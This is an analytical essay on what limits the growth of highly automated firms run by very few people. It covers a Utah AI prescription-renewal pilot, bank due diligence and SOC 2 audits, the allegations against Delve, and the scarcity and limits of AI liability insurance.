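Utah required doctors to review a set number of an AI system's decisions before it could act alone. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without involving a doctor each time. The system cannot write new prescriptions, and the pilot excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may handle that class by itself. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the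 system's decisions.

The first batch is a sensible test, but a small one. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the doctors have only a 22% chance of seeing any such case among 250. If they see none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), which would mean up to 120 dangerous renewals a month out of 10,000. The test can catch a system that is often wrong, but random checks have to continue afterwards to find rarer errors.

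The performance figure that Doctronic gave the state before the pilot has a similar weakness. The company compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent care cases and found that they agreed on treatment in 99.2% of them. Treating urgent care patients is a different task from renewing prescriptions, where the main danger is that something about the patient has changed since the doctor last saw them. Agreement is also a poor measure of harm, because the four disagreements could have been trivial or fatal.

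### What most highly automated firms lack

Each regulator had something it could count. This is the easiest part to copy, because a business run by software records nearly everything it does, but choosing what to count is harder. Polsia could stay under a cap on customers and still widen its oversight gap fivefold by going from one task a night for each customer to five. A cap on tasks would prevent this, but the regulator would need a source other than the firm's own reports to check the count. A payment processor such as Stripe could confirm how many sales the firm made, but not how many emails its agents sent.

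The count must also cover everything the owner controls. Otherwise, an owner whose agents can set up a website in an afternoon could start a second company as soon as the first reached its limit. The Fed's cap applied to the whole Wells Fargo group, and the OCC counted TD's two banks together.

Regulators could also set a test that a firm must pass to be released from a growth limit, although few have written one for highly automated firms. Boeing knew it had to show that it could build 47 planes a month without a rise in defects. Wells Fargo had to satisfy the Fed about its governance, which took far longer and was harder to predict. An automated firm could take a simulated emergency test like NuScale's and repeat part of it whenever it replaced its AI models.

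Most of these firms have no inspector. Supervisors follow a large bank all year round, and the FAA has staff in Boeing's factories. There are only a few companies like these, but thousands of solo operators on Stripe have more than $1 million in revenue. If each review took two weeks, one inspector could do about 25 a year, so reviewing 5,000 firms annually would take 200 inspectors. Firms could pay outside reviewers instead, as Wells Fargo did. The subscription company that charges $49 a month and spends $35 a month on each customer would have about $1.7 million a year left over at a cap of 10,000 customers, enough to pay for a $100,000 review. With 500 customers, it would have only $84,000 left over, which wouldn't cover the review.

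The most important thing regulators lack for limiting the growth of Polsia or Medvi is a licence that the firm itself needs. Wells Fargo needed the Fed's permission to own a bank, Boeing needs a certificate for every plane, and Doctronic depends on Utah's agreement to let software do a prescriber's work. Polsia's business is easy to count, but it doesn't depend on any such permission. Medvi's doctors and pharmacies have licences, but Medvi uses more than one supplier, so if a regulator restricted one, it could move its customers to another.

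## When do enterprise customers refuse a supplier with very few staff?

Polsia and Medvi need no licence of their own, but a firm that sells to banks, hospitals or government agencies needs each customer to accept it as a supplier. These customers examine a supplier before they sign a contract, which is known as due diligence, and they can reject a firm for having too few staff without any new law.

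Suppose one person owns a firm whose agents handle disputed card payments. When a bank's customer reports a wrong charge, the agents gather the evidence and decide whether to refund it. A bank is considering a contract with the firm worth $100,000 a year.

### What does the bank ask before it signs?

The bank first sends a security questionnaire, with questions such as who can see customer data and how the firm tests software changes. The owner can answer many of them well, because the firm rents its servers from a large cloud company with its own security staff and has one laptop to protect instead of hundreds.

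Separation of duties is harder, because the bank will want to know who approves a software change before it goes live, and the owner has no second person to name. A second agent could approve the first agent's changes, but the owner can rewrite both agents' instructions. The owner can instead offer what auditors call compensating controls, which substitute for a control that a firm is too small to operate. For example, the owner could pay an outside engineer to review every change and keep a log that the owner cannot edit.

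Two employees can set up their software so that neither can release a change until the other has approved it. But when one is on holiday, the other can't release a change without breaking the rule, whereas a firm of three can still follow it with one person away.

The bank will also ask what happens if the owner falls ill. Carbone's *The One-Person Compliance Team* describes the same problem in companies that leave all their compliance work to one employee. Illness and parental leave clash with fixed deadlines, and much of what the employee knows is not written down. Carbone's company sells an alternative to such employees, but the weakness is real, and worse in a firm where one person does everything. A contractor with emergency access could restart the servers, but might not know why the agents reject certain disputes.

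A supplier with very few staff may also struggle to cover the nights. Since 2022, US regulators have required many of a bank's suppliers to tell it as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt their service for four hours or more. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays. A firm of five could do it only if its staff did little else. Most small firms rely on automated alerts and take turns being on call, which works with two or three people. One person can cover the nights for a while, as Maor Shlomo did at Base44 by setting an alarm every few hours, but the bank's contract may last several years.

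The firm may do better on the financial check. With only one salary to pay, it can be very profitable, and its accounts may look healthier than those of a startup with 40 employees. But it may have few assets, and its standard contract may limit its liability to the bank to one year's fees. If a faulty update makes the agents wrongly reject 10,000 disputes worth $200 each, the bank may have to repay its customers $2 million and could recover only $100,000 from the firm.

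The bank can negotiate a higher limit, but the promise is worth no more than the firm can pay, so the bank will ask for proof of insurance. A policy with a $2 million limit would cover this loss if it doesn't exclude harm caused by AI. Whether the bank signs may therefore depend on how much cover insurers sell for AI mistakes.

The contract will probably also let the bank audit the firm, and require the firm to report security breaches and changes in key personnel. After signing, the bank monitors whether the firm keeps its promises. KPMG's list of things for a bank to watch includes changes in a supplier's finances, audit results and key personnel, who at a one-person firm are the whole staff.

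### Why do banks have to ask?

A bank remains responsible for work it hires another company to do. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023 by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, describes what a careful bank typically considers, including the supplier's depth of staffing, plans for replacing key people, segregation of duties, finances and insurance. Under the guidance, banks should be stricter when a failure could seriously harm their customers or their own finances.

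The guidance sets no minimum number of employees. Under the guidance, if a young company lacks a track record or cannot provide some of the information, the bank can look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose another supplier. Its advice against contracts that reward a supplier for volume or speed without regard for accuracy applies directly to highly automated firms. Paying the disputes firm for each closed case, for example, would give its owner a reason to widen the oversight gap.

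Regulators may soon loosen this framework. On September 11, 2026, they proposed a shorter replacement, partly because banks had read the 2023 text as a reason to avoid newer suppliers, according to National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance*. Under the proposal, a bank could judge a startup partly by its managers' qualifications and experience, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Insurance and back-up providers could lower the risk the bank assigns to a supplier. This would help a sole owner with 20 years in banking, but less so if the owner could not supply information the bank reasonably needed, because, according to the proposal, other sources of information may then be insufficient.

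The 2023 guidance stays in effect until the regulators adopt a new version. They have extended the comment period on the proposed version to December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Neither version is binding, but banks will still be liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities. For this reason, Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) warns financial technology firms not to expect less scrutiny from banks.

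The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the customer and its regulators inspect the supplier, and the supplier must have emergency plans that it has tested. The customer must also generally send its regulator a first report of a major incident within 24 hours of learning of it, so it needs a supplier that can explain what went wrong even at a weekend.

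DORA sets no minimum number of staff either, but it requires a bank's contract with a supplier to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves to another supplier. A sole owner who agrees to this cannot fulfil it if the bank has to move because the owner has died.

### Government contracts and turnover

Public buyers often look at a bidder's turnover. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, they may require a minimum yearly turnover, normally of no more than twice the contract's estimated value. This ceiling protects small firms from excessive demands, but a permitted demand can still keep a new firm from bidding for larger contracts. If every buyer asked for the maximum, a firm with a yearly turnover of €400,000 could not bid for any contract worth more than €200,000.

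The turnover test is a poor guide to oversight because a highly automated firm has high sales for its number of staff. A firm with one employee and €10 million in turnover would qualify for a €5 million contract, while a competitor with 80 employees and €4 million in turnover could be excluded. The directive also lets buyers ask for a bidder's average number of staff over the past three years, which is more relevant. But a bidder can rely on another company's staff or finances if it proves that it will be able to use them.

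### What does a SOC 2 report test?

Buyers can't inspect every supplier themselves. According to Amazon Business, the average enterprise managed 286 vendors in 2025, up from 237 the year before. If each took two days a year to review, reviewing them all would take 572 working days, more than two people's full-time work. Buyers therefore rely heavily on audit reports. The usual one for US software suppliers is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the controls that protect a company's systems and data.

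A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers how a company's controls are designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add other subjects. One of these, "processing integrity", concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. This optional subject is the part of the report closest to what a buyer of automated decisions needs to know.

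A small firm can pass because a SOC 2 audit mostly tests whether the firm follows its own stated controls. Suppose the disputes firm states that its owner reviews 40 decisions every day. The auditor picks a sample of days and checks that the owner reviewed 40 on each. The firm passes whether its agents made 400 decisions a day or 40,000, although the share the owner reviews falls from 10% to 0.1%. A demanding auditor might ask whether 40 is enough, but SOC 2 doesn't set a required ratio of reviews to decisions.

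An audit report also goes out of date. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to ask which systems the audit covered, when they were tested and what has changed since. The last question matters most for a firm that can triple its customers in the six months after an audit without hiring anyone.

Agents can also cause harm even when every control works. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) points out that a series of actions can be risky even if each is authorised. For example, one agent may be allowed to update a customer's bank details and another to send refunds. If a thief persuades the first to change the details, the second will send the customer's refunds to the thief. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls, but their point is easy to check against any firm's list of permissions.

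A company that buys work done by AI agents could ask the supplier for better evidence. An expert quoted by Reworked says that procurement teams most often overlook whether a supplier can reconstruct who authorised an agent's actions. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a standard record, developed with the World Economic Forum, of what an agent may do, under which conditions and who oversees it. A sole owner could prepare one for each agent. Buyers could also ask about AIUC-1, a newer standard written for AI agents. But a list of permissions doesn't show how many mistakes get through. To measure this, the bank could send the disputes firm 500 cases whose answers it already knows, and repeat the test whenever the firm's volume doubles.

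### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is reliable only if the audit behind it was done properly. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that uses software to prepare companies for these audits, of helping them obtain reports they had not earned. Delve had raised $32 million and was valued at $300 million.

*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) is a post by someone who claims to work for one of Delve's customers. According to the post, Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had examined anything. The audit firms then allegedly signed nearly identical reports for hundreds of companies. Such an arrangement would break the basic auditing rule that a party that helps set up controls must not also judge them.

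Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports. It described the board minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit, and attributed the reports' similarity to common standards. About two weeks after the accusations, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard, but also that the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen data from it.

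How the documents leaked doesn't affect whether the reports were accurate. Delve removed audit firms that did not meet its standards and stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work. These changes give the criticism some support, but they don't establish that anyone knowingly faked a report. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to other providers.

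The customer described in the post adopted Delve's standard policies although it knew they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. A sole owner has even less time and is more tempted to accept such policies unchanged. Delve had also cut this customer's price from $15,000 to $6,000, so the report took little money or effort to get. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a buyer who relies on such a report may be liable if something goes wrong.

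### Do buyers really turn small firms away?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how often large buyers reject a supplier for having too few staff. Most of what exists is opinion, much of it from companies that sell compliance services. Constantin (2026) claims in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* that AI startups lose contracts because they have no SOC 2 report. The article is about the advertising campaign of a company that helps startups get one.

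Drata, another seller of compliance software, describes an AI company with a single founder in *One Founder, One Laptop, One Path to SOC 2* (2026). The founder's talks with customers had stalled because he had no SOC 2 report. He signed a three-year agreement with Drata and began preparing for an audit without hiring anyone. The case study does not name him or show that he finished the audit or won a contract. If the account is accurate, his customers objected to the lack of a report rather than to how few staff he had.

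Claire Vo's app, which she ran alone at first, also had customers in financial services and healthcare. But the app helps write product plans, so it is a low-risk purchase. A bank would probably vet a firm more carefully if that firm decided refunds for the bank's customers.

The best evidence from buyers concerns banks. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), four trade groups draw on a discussion among banks, technology companies, and current and former regulators. Participants said that many smaller suppliers could not answer due diligence requests properly because they did not know what the law and regulators expect of banks. This frustrated banks as much as a large supplier's refusal to cooperate. The report gives no figures for lost contracts, and the problem it describes is inexperience,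 which a firm run by one well-informed founder might avoid.

In Khaleej Times' *How AI could turn small teams into billion-dollar businesses* (2026), Carla Hinson of the property software company MRI Software considers very lean firms plausible in software but less so in property management, where owners, tenants and regulators need someone they can trust. She gives no example of a firm that lost business for this reason.

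Answering customers' questions may slow a small firm down more than outright refusals do. Suppose each large customer takes 20 hours a year of questionnaires, calls and audits, and the owner can spare 900 hours. The owner's time then limits the firm to 45 such customers. But agents can fill in questionnaires too. Kaushik notes that even Delve's critic acknowledged that Delve's AI had automated 70% of one questionnaire. If questionnaires make up half of the 20 hours, automating 70% of that half would leave 13 hours for each customer, and the firm could keep 69.

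A plan by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, could raise the number further. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a voluntary organisation whose assessors would certify suppliers and list them in a registry for all banks. One benefit, according to *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a document about the plan, is fewer repeated requests from individual banks. Clark Hill asks whether certification might become a requirement in practice. If it did, the organisation could set a growth condition for the whole industry, for example by requiring suppliers to be certified again each time their volume doubled.

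### How can a small firm avoid the pressure?

The simplest way for a firm with very few staff to avoid being refused is to sell to customers who don't send questionnaires or demand to see an insurance policy, as Polsia and Medvi do.

A firm that does sell to large buyers can offer them a low price. Suppose the one-person firm would charge the bank $100,000 a year for handling disputes, and an established company would charge $300,000. The bank estimates that the small firm is two percentage points more likely to fail in any year, and that a failure would cost the bank $3 million. The added risk then amounts to an expected loss of $60,000 a year. Even if the bank spends another $50,000 on extra monitoring and a back-up supplier, it saves $90,000 by choosing the small firm. If a failure would cost $15 million, the added expected loss is $300,000, which is more than the difference in price,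 and the bank should choose the established company. But the bank will count only the harm it expects to pay for, so losses that its customers never notice won't affect the choice.

Escrow can partly make up for the lack of a successor. The firm leaves a copy of its source code with an independent company, which releases it to the bank if the firm goes bankrupt or another agreed event occurs. The 2023 guidance suggests such agreements for software. But a bank that took over the disputes service would also need the agents' instructions, access to the same AI model and someone who understands how the parts fit together. Escrow also doesn't prevent or correct wrong decisions while the firm is in business.

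The firm can also sell through a larger company. If an established payments company includes the disputes service in its own product, the bank signs with that company and examines its staff, finances and insurance. Under the regulators' 2026 proposal, the bank would oversee a subcontractor mostly through the main supplier, so oversight of the small firm would depend on how carefully the payments company checks it. The payments company has good reason to be careful if it is liable to the bank for the small firm's mistakes. Some resellers only handle the billing, though, and the buyer must still contract with the small firm for the service itself.

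Suppliers can avoid customers' checks more easily as they become more successful. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that banks often lack the bargaining power to get information or audit rights from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI. These are very large companies, but a one-person firm could gain some of the same power if hundreds of banks came to depend on its software. A bank can easily refuse the firm when it has three customers, but by the time it has 300, the bank may be far less able to oversee it and may have no other supplier ready to take over.

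## How much insurance can such a firm buy, and when does a shortage stop it growing?

A bank that asks the one-person disputes firm for a $2 million policy assumes that some insurer will cover mistakes by AI agents. In late 2026, businesses get most of their cover for such mistakes from policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. A policy that pays for injuries or professional mistakes normally pays whatever the cause, so it covers those caused by AI unless an exclusion removes them.

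Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) credits the same figure to a July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance. Aon contributed to that report, so both articles are probably citing the same estimate. Some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings are overblown and serve to sell new policies.

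Silent cover is least certain for firms with few people. In an example from National Law Review, an AI tool puts a false note in a patient's record. If a doctor reads the note and misses the error, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, and the doctor's professional liability policy should pay. If the note triggers a prescription that nobody reads, the insurer can argue that no professional made a mistake. Cyber policies have a similar gap. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most of them are designed for a break-in or another security event, whereas an agent can cause a loss using access that the firm gave it on purpose.

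In *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects many traditional policies to cover AI losses, but Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, finds that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave firms exposed to significant harms from AI. Both could be right, since a policy may cover losses from a biased hiring tool but not from a runaway AI agent.

### Exclusions filed and exclusions applied

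Much of the standard wording in US business insurance comes from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Form CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of harm. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injuries and property damage caused by a firm's products or finished work.

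These forms would remove little of the disputes firm's cover. Its mistakes cost customers money but rarely injure anyone or damage property, so a general liability policy would not have paid for most of them. A company like Medvi has more to lose, because either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove cover for an AI-written advertisement that libelled a competitor. Verisk is also considering an exclusion for AI agents. Most agents already run on generative AI, but a separate form would settle whether a payment sent by an agent "arises from" generative AI.

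The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Berkley wrote it for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so the insurer could refuse to pay merely because a plaintiff claimed that AI was involved. A conventional company would lose part of its cover, but a firm whose agents do nearly all the work would lose cover for almost everything its owner would want to insure. The exclusion's breadth may make it harder to enforce, because judges read ambiguous wording against the insurer, and a definition of AI that includes predictive text is open to challenge.

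An insurer licensed in a US state generally has to file new policy wording with the state's regulator before using it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026 and that regulators approved over 80% of the requests. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

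The records are separate for each state, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states adds at least 40 to the total. "In force" means that the insurer may attach the exclusion to a policy, not that it has done so. AIG, a large insurer with that option, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically but told regulators it had no plans to use this one. When Insurance Journal asked in July, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited. The count also leaves out specialist insurers that don't have to file their wording, so it could be too low in that respect.

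Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wants insurers to limit AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to use other insurers if one did so. He argued that AI is becoming part of so many ordinary activities that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss, so exclusions would lead to disputes (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, added that there had been very few claims so far. Marsh represents the buyers of insurance, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions. It places enough business to make insurers hesitate, but a one-person firm that buys a standard small-business policy has no such bargaining power.

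### The policies that cover AI by name

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI mistakes. The policy closest to the needs of a highly automated firm comes from Cowbell, a US insurer of small and medium-sized businesses. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), Cowbell will sell the policy from January 1, 2027 to businesses whose AI agents act for them in, for example, payments and customer service. It will cover both the firm's own losses and claims by others when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or gives wrong information.

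*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's examples, which is very close to an oversight gap. A bookkeeping firm's agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates and without human review, and the clients pay penalties and sue the firm. Cowbell presents this as a loss the policy is meant to address, although it will first look at how a firm monitors its agents, what they may do and which controls apply to them. It will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which gives it more freedom over wording and prices but usually means that no state fund pays claims if the insurer fails.

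Cowbell (2026) also has an earlier cyber insurance product that includes AI incidents, for larger businesses with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue. Corgi (2026), an insurer for startups, adds AI cover to the policies that technology companies buy for professional mistakes. The table also includes the specialists whose limits Hindustan Times and CSIS report.

| Insurer | What it covers | Highest limit |
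|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | $50 million |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents certified against its standard | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulation | $25 million |
| Cowbell, larger companies | Cyber incidents, including some caused by AI | $10 million |
| Cowbell, small firms | A firm's own losses and claims by others after an AI incident | None announced |
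| Corgi | AI failures, as an addition to a startup's existing policy | None announced |

Medvi's 2025 sales of $401 million would fall within the range for Cowbell's larger policy, whose limit equals 2.5% of those sales. But an insurer might refuse a company with Medvi's record, and some insurers avoid whole fields. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla covers nothing related to medical diagnosis or mental health. It also mentions a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

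The special policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only the model and purpose that the firm has declared. A firm that switched models, as Polsia did from Claude to Chinese ones, could then lose its cover unless it told the insurer. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the firm cannot explain, which could include almost any large AI model.

### Why are the limits so low?

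Insurers have little experience on which to base prices. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, and found a mismatch between fast adoption and a fragmented insurance market. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property, so neither does much to help an insurer estimate how often an agent will pay the wrong supplier. Losses so far also vary enormously. CSIS's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, for Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

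A bigger obstacle is that many firms could fail together. RAND identifies five ways in which AI losses could build up across different kinds of insurance. Suppose an insurer sells each of 1,000 firms a policy with a $1 million limit, and each firm has a 0.5% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer can expect five claims a year, or $5 million. If it charges each firm $10,000 a year, it collects $10 million in premiums, and if the failures are unrelated, claims will exceed premiums in fewer than 2% of years.

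Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in it hits all of them. Claims still average $5 million a year, but they come as a single $1 billion loss about once every 200 years. The insurer needs to have nearly that much money ready at all times. If its investors want a return of 5% a year for keeping it available, this costs $50 million a year, ten times the expected claims. The premium would have to rise from $10,000 to about $55,000.

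Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes, because firms use different models in different ways. An insurer can't easily find out how close its customers are to the second case, so a low limit is the simplest protection. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, considers errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, but not failures that hit many organisations at once. He therefore advises narrow cover with conservative limits.

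### When does missing cover stop a firm?

A firm without insurance can keep growing unless the law, its customers or lenders, or its own owner's caution stops it.

The law requires insurance mainly in licensed professions. Garfield, the AI law firm, must carry professional indemnity insurance, and its regulator restricts what insurers may exclude from it. An insurer worried about AI therefore has to charge more or turn the firm away, and a law firm that nobody will insure must close. But the required minimum applies to each claim, so Garfield could grow from 100 clients to 10,000 without the law requiring more cover, although its insurer may raise the premium.

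Large customers often require proof of insurance, as the bank does with the disputes firm. Lenders commonly require it for property they have financed, but a firm that rents its computing has little property to finance.

Without such a demand, the owner decides whether to expand uninsured, and owners whose firms could cause far more harm than they could pay for may care least about cover. The judgment-proof firm described earlier had $5 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm. Full cover would cost at least $1 million a year, the average annual claim, but would save the owner only $50,000 a year on average, because bankruptcy already limits the firm's loss to $5 million. The owner wouldn't buy the policy even if it were available, so a shortage wouldn't affect the decision to expand. An owner with $100 million to lose might well decide not to expand without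 cover.

That owner could also self-insure, by keeping enough of the firm's own money to pay for its mistakes. The largest AI developers have little choice but to do this. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims against it. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money, and that Anthropic is using some of its own funds for its $1.5 billion settlement. Some large companies put their reserves in a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive makes the reserve more orderly, but it adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance.

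A profitable highly automated firm is well placed to build a reserve because it pays so few salaries. If Medvi had kept back 5% of its 2025 sales, it would have had $20 million, twice the limit of Cowbell's policy for larger companies. The difficulty is proving that the money will still be there when it's needed, since the owner can spend it at any time. A cautious customer may therefore want it held in an account that the owner can't empty.

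The firm also can't expect to recover much from the company whose model it rents. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS describes other developers' terms as comparable. A firm that paid $300,000 for a model over those 12 months could recover at most that amount, even if a flaw in the model cost its own customers $50 million. The main exception is intellectual property claims, against which the large developers do protect their customers.

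### Forty customers and one policy

Suppose the disputes firm has signed forty banks and bought a policy with a $50 million limit, the most that Munich Re or AIUC offers. The limit covers all claims in a year, so a single bank could recover up to $50 million for a costly mistake by the agents, but if a faulty update hit all forty banks equally, each could recover at most $1.25 million.

The second case is realistic because agents repeat their mistakes, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* also warns. If each bank loses $3 million, the total is $120 million. The insurer pays $50 million, and the firm owes the other $70 million, which it almost certainly doesn't have. Many US liability policies also deduct legal fees from the limit. If the lawyers cost $10 million, each bank's share of the insurance payout falls from $1.25 million to $1 million.

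Each bank that understood this could demand $10 million of cover reserved for it alone. The firm could then serve only five banks. To keep all forty, it would need $400 million, more than OpenAI reportedly bought. If Munich Re, AIUC and Armilla all agreed to insure the firm against the same flaw, it could combine their highest limits to get $125 million, enough for twelve banks.

The cost of insurance might stop the firm before it reached the limit. At $100,000 a contract, forty banks bring in $4 million a year. If insurers charged 2% of the policy limit, a $50 million policy would cost $1 million, or a quarter of revenue. With only five banks, the firm would bring in $500,000 and couldn't afford the policy.

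A shortage of insurance can limit the firm's size, but only if customers ask for cover of their own. Usually a buyer asks for a certificate that shows the supplier's limit, and the firm can send the same certificate to all forty banks. Each bank sees $50 million of cover without needing to know about the other 39. A bank could find out by asking how many customers share the limit and whether they all depend on the same model.

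### What governments did in earlier shortages

Private insurers were also unwilling to provide enough cover for nuclear power in the 1950s. A US government study in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Insurers pooled their money to offer about $60 million per reactor, less than 1% of that amount. Some cover was therefore available, although CSIS writes that insurers would not cover nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. Manufacturers and utilities told Congress they would not risk their companies with so little cover.

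Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added up to $500 million of government cover for each accident and limited total liability to $560 million. The operator of a large reactor had to buy as much private insurance as it could get on reasonable terms. Because the requirement depended on what insurers were willing to sell, a shortage of private insurance could not hold the industry back. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments that all reactor operators would owe after an accident. It has extended the law to 2065, and the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors.

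The shortage of insurance therefore didn't determine how fast nuclear power grew. But the industry had a regulator that licensed every plant and set the number of operators each one needed. If a government offered similar protection to highly automated firms that had no such regulator, it would remove one of the few pressures on them.

A shortage of insurance limited England's private building inspectors more directly. Builders there can hire a private inspector instead of the local council to check that a project meets building regulations. In 2019 these inspectors could work only with insurance on terms the government had approved. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, insurers reduced cover for fire safety, and by 2019 some inspection firms could not renew on the required terms. Without insurance they could not take on new projects, and councils had to take over work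 from firms that stopped.

The government let the insurance shortage limit some firms, then relaxed the rules so that inspectors could work with policies that excluded certain fire safety claims. The inspectors could stay in business, but without full cover for the risk that had worried insurers. A regulator that requires AI law firms or payment companies to carry insurance could face the same choice if most policies excluded AI-related claims. Accepting the exclusion would be the easiest way to keep the firms open, but clients would bear more of the risk.

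CSIS adds two examples of governments backing terrorism insurance, the UK in 1993 and the US in 2002. It also describes a shortage that governments caused on purpose. In 2012, US and European sanctions cut off most tankers carrying Iranian oil from the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require, and Iran's exports fell sharply. These cases suggest that a government will let an insurance shortage stop an activity if it wants that result, and will otherwise find a way around the shortage.

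These examples are few and selective, because people rarely write about industries that stayed small for lack of insurance. One-person firms also have less political influence than power companies. Some industry officials have called for a US government backstop for AI, but mainly because large developers face enormous liabilities. For a small firm, looser insurance requirements seem more likely than public money.

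### Does the insurers' retreat slow useful adoption?

CSIS sees the shortage as a threat to the economy. It argues that most American businesses are effectively prohibited from doing anything they can't insure, because customers routinely refuse uninsured suppliers. Insurers are excluding AI because they can't see how a business uses it, so they may turn away careful and careless firms alike. The result could be harsher than any law Congress has seriously considered, even though no elected official chose it. Small companies would suffer most, because large ones can bear their own losses. CSIS contrasts this with China, where the government has told insurers to support AI and other favoured technologies.

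A shortage of insurance can hold back careful firms too. Suppose two firms each save their customers $1 million a year, but one causes $100,000 a year in harm on average and the other $2 million. An insurer that could tell them apart would cover the first cheaply and charge the second more than its service is worth. An insurer that can't may refuse both, which would prevent $2.1 million a year in harm but also lose the first firm's net benefit of $900,000 a year.

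It is much less clear whether this is happening on a large scale. CSIS reproduces a grid from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Most combinations would be excluded for any kind of risk, because each policy covers only certain losses. A cyber policy, for example, doesn't cover broken bones. The number of risks that no policy covers matters more, and the grid shows that only some of the 14 are excluded from every policy. A Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers found that over 90% wanted cover for AI threats and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey shows that companies want cover, but it doesn't show that they have given up on AI for lack of it.

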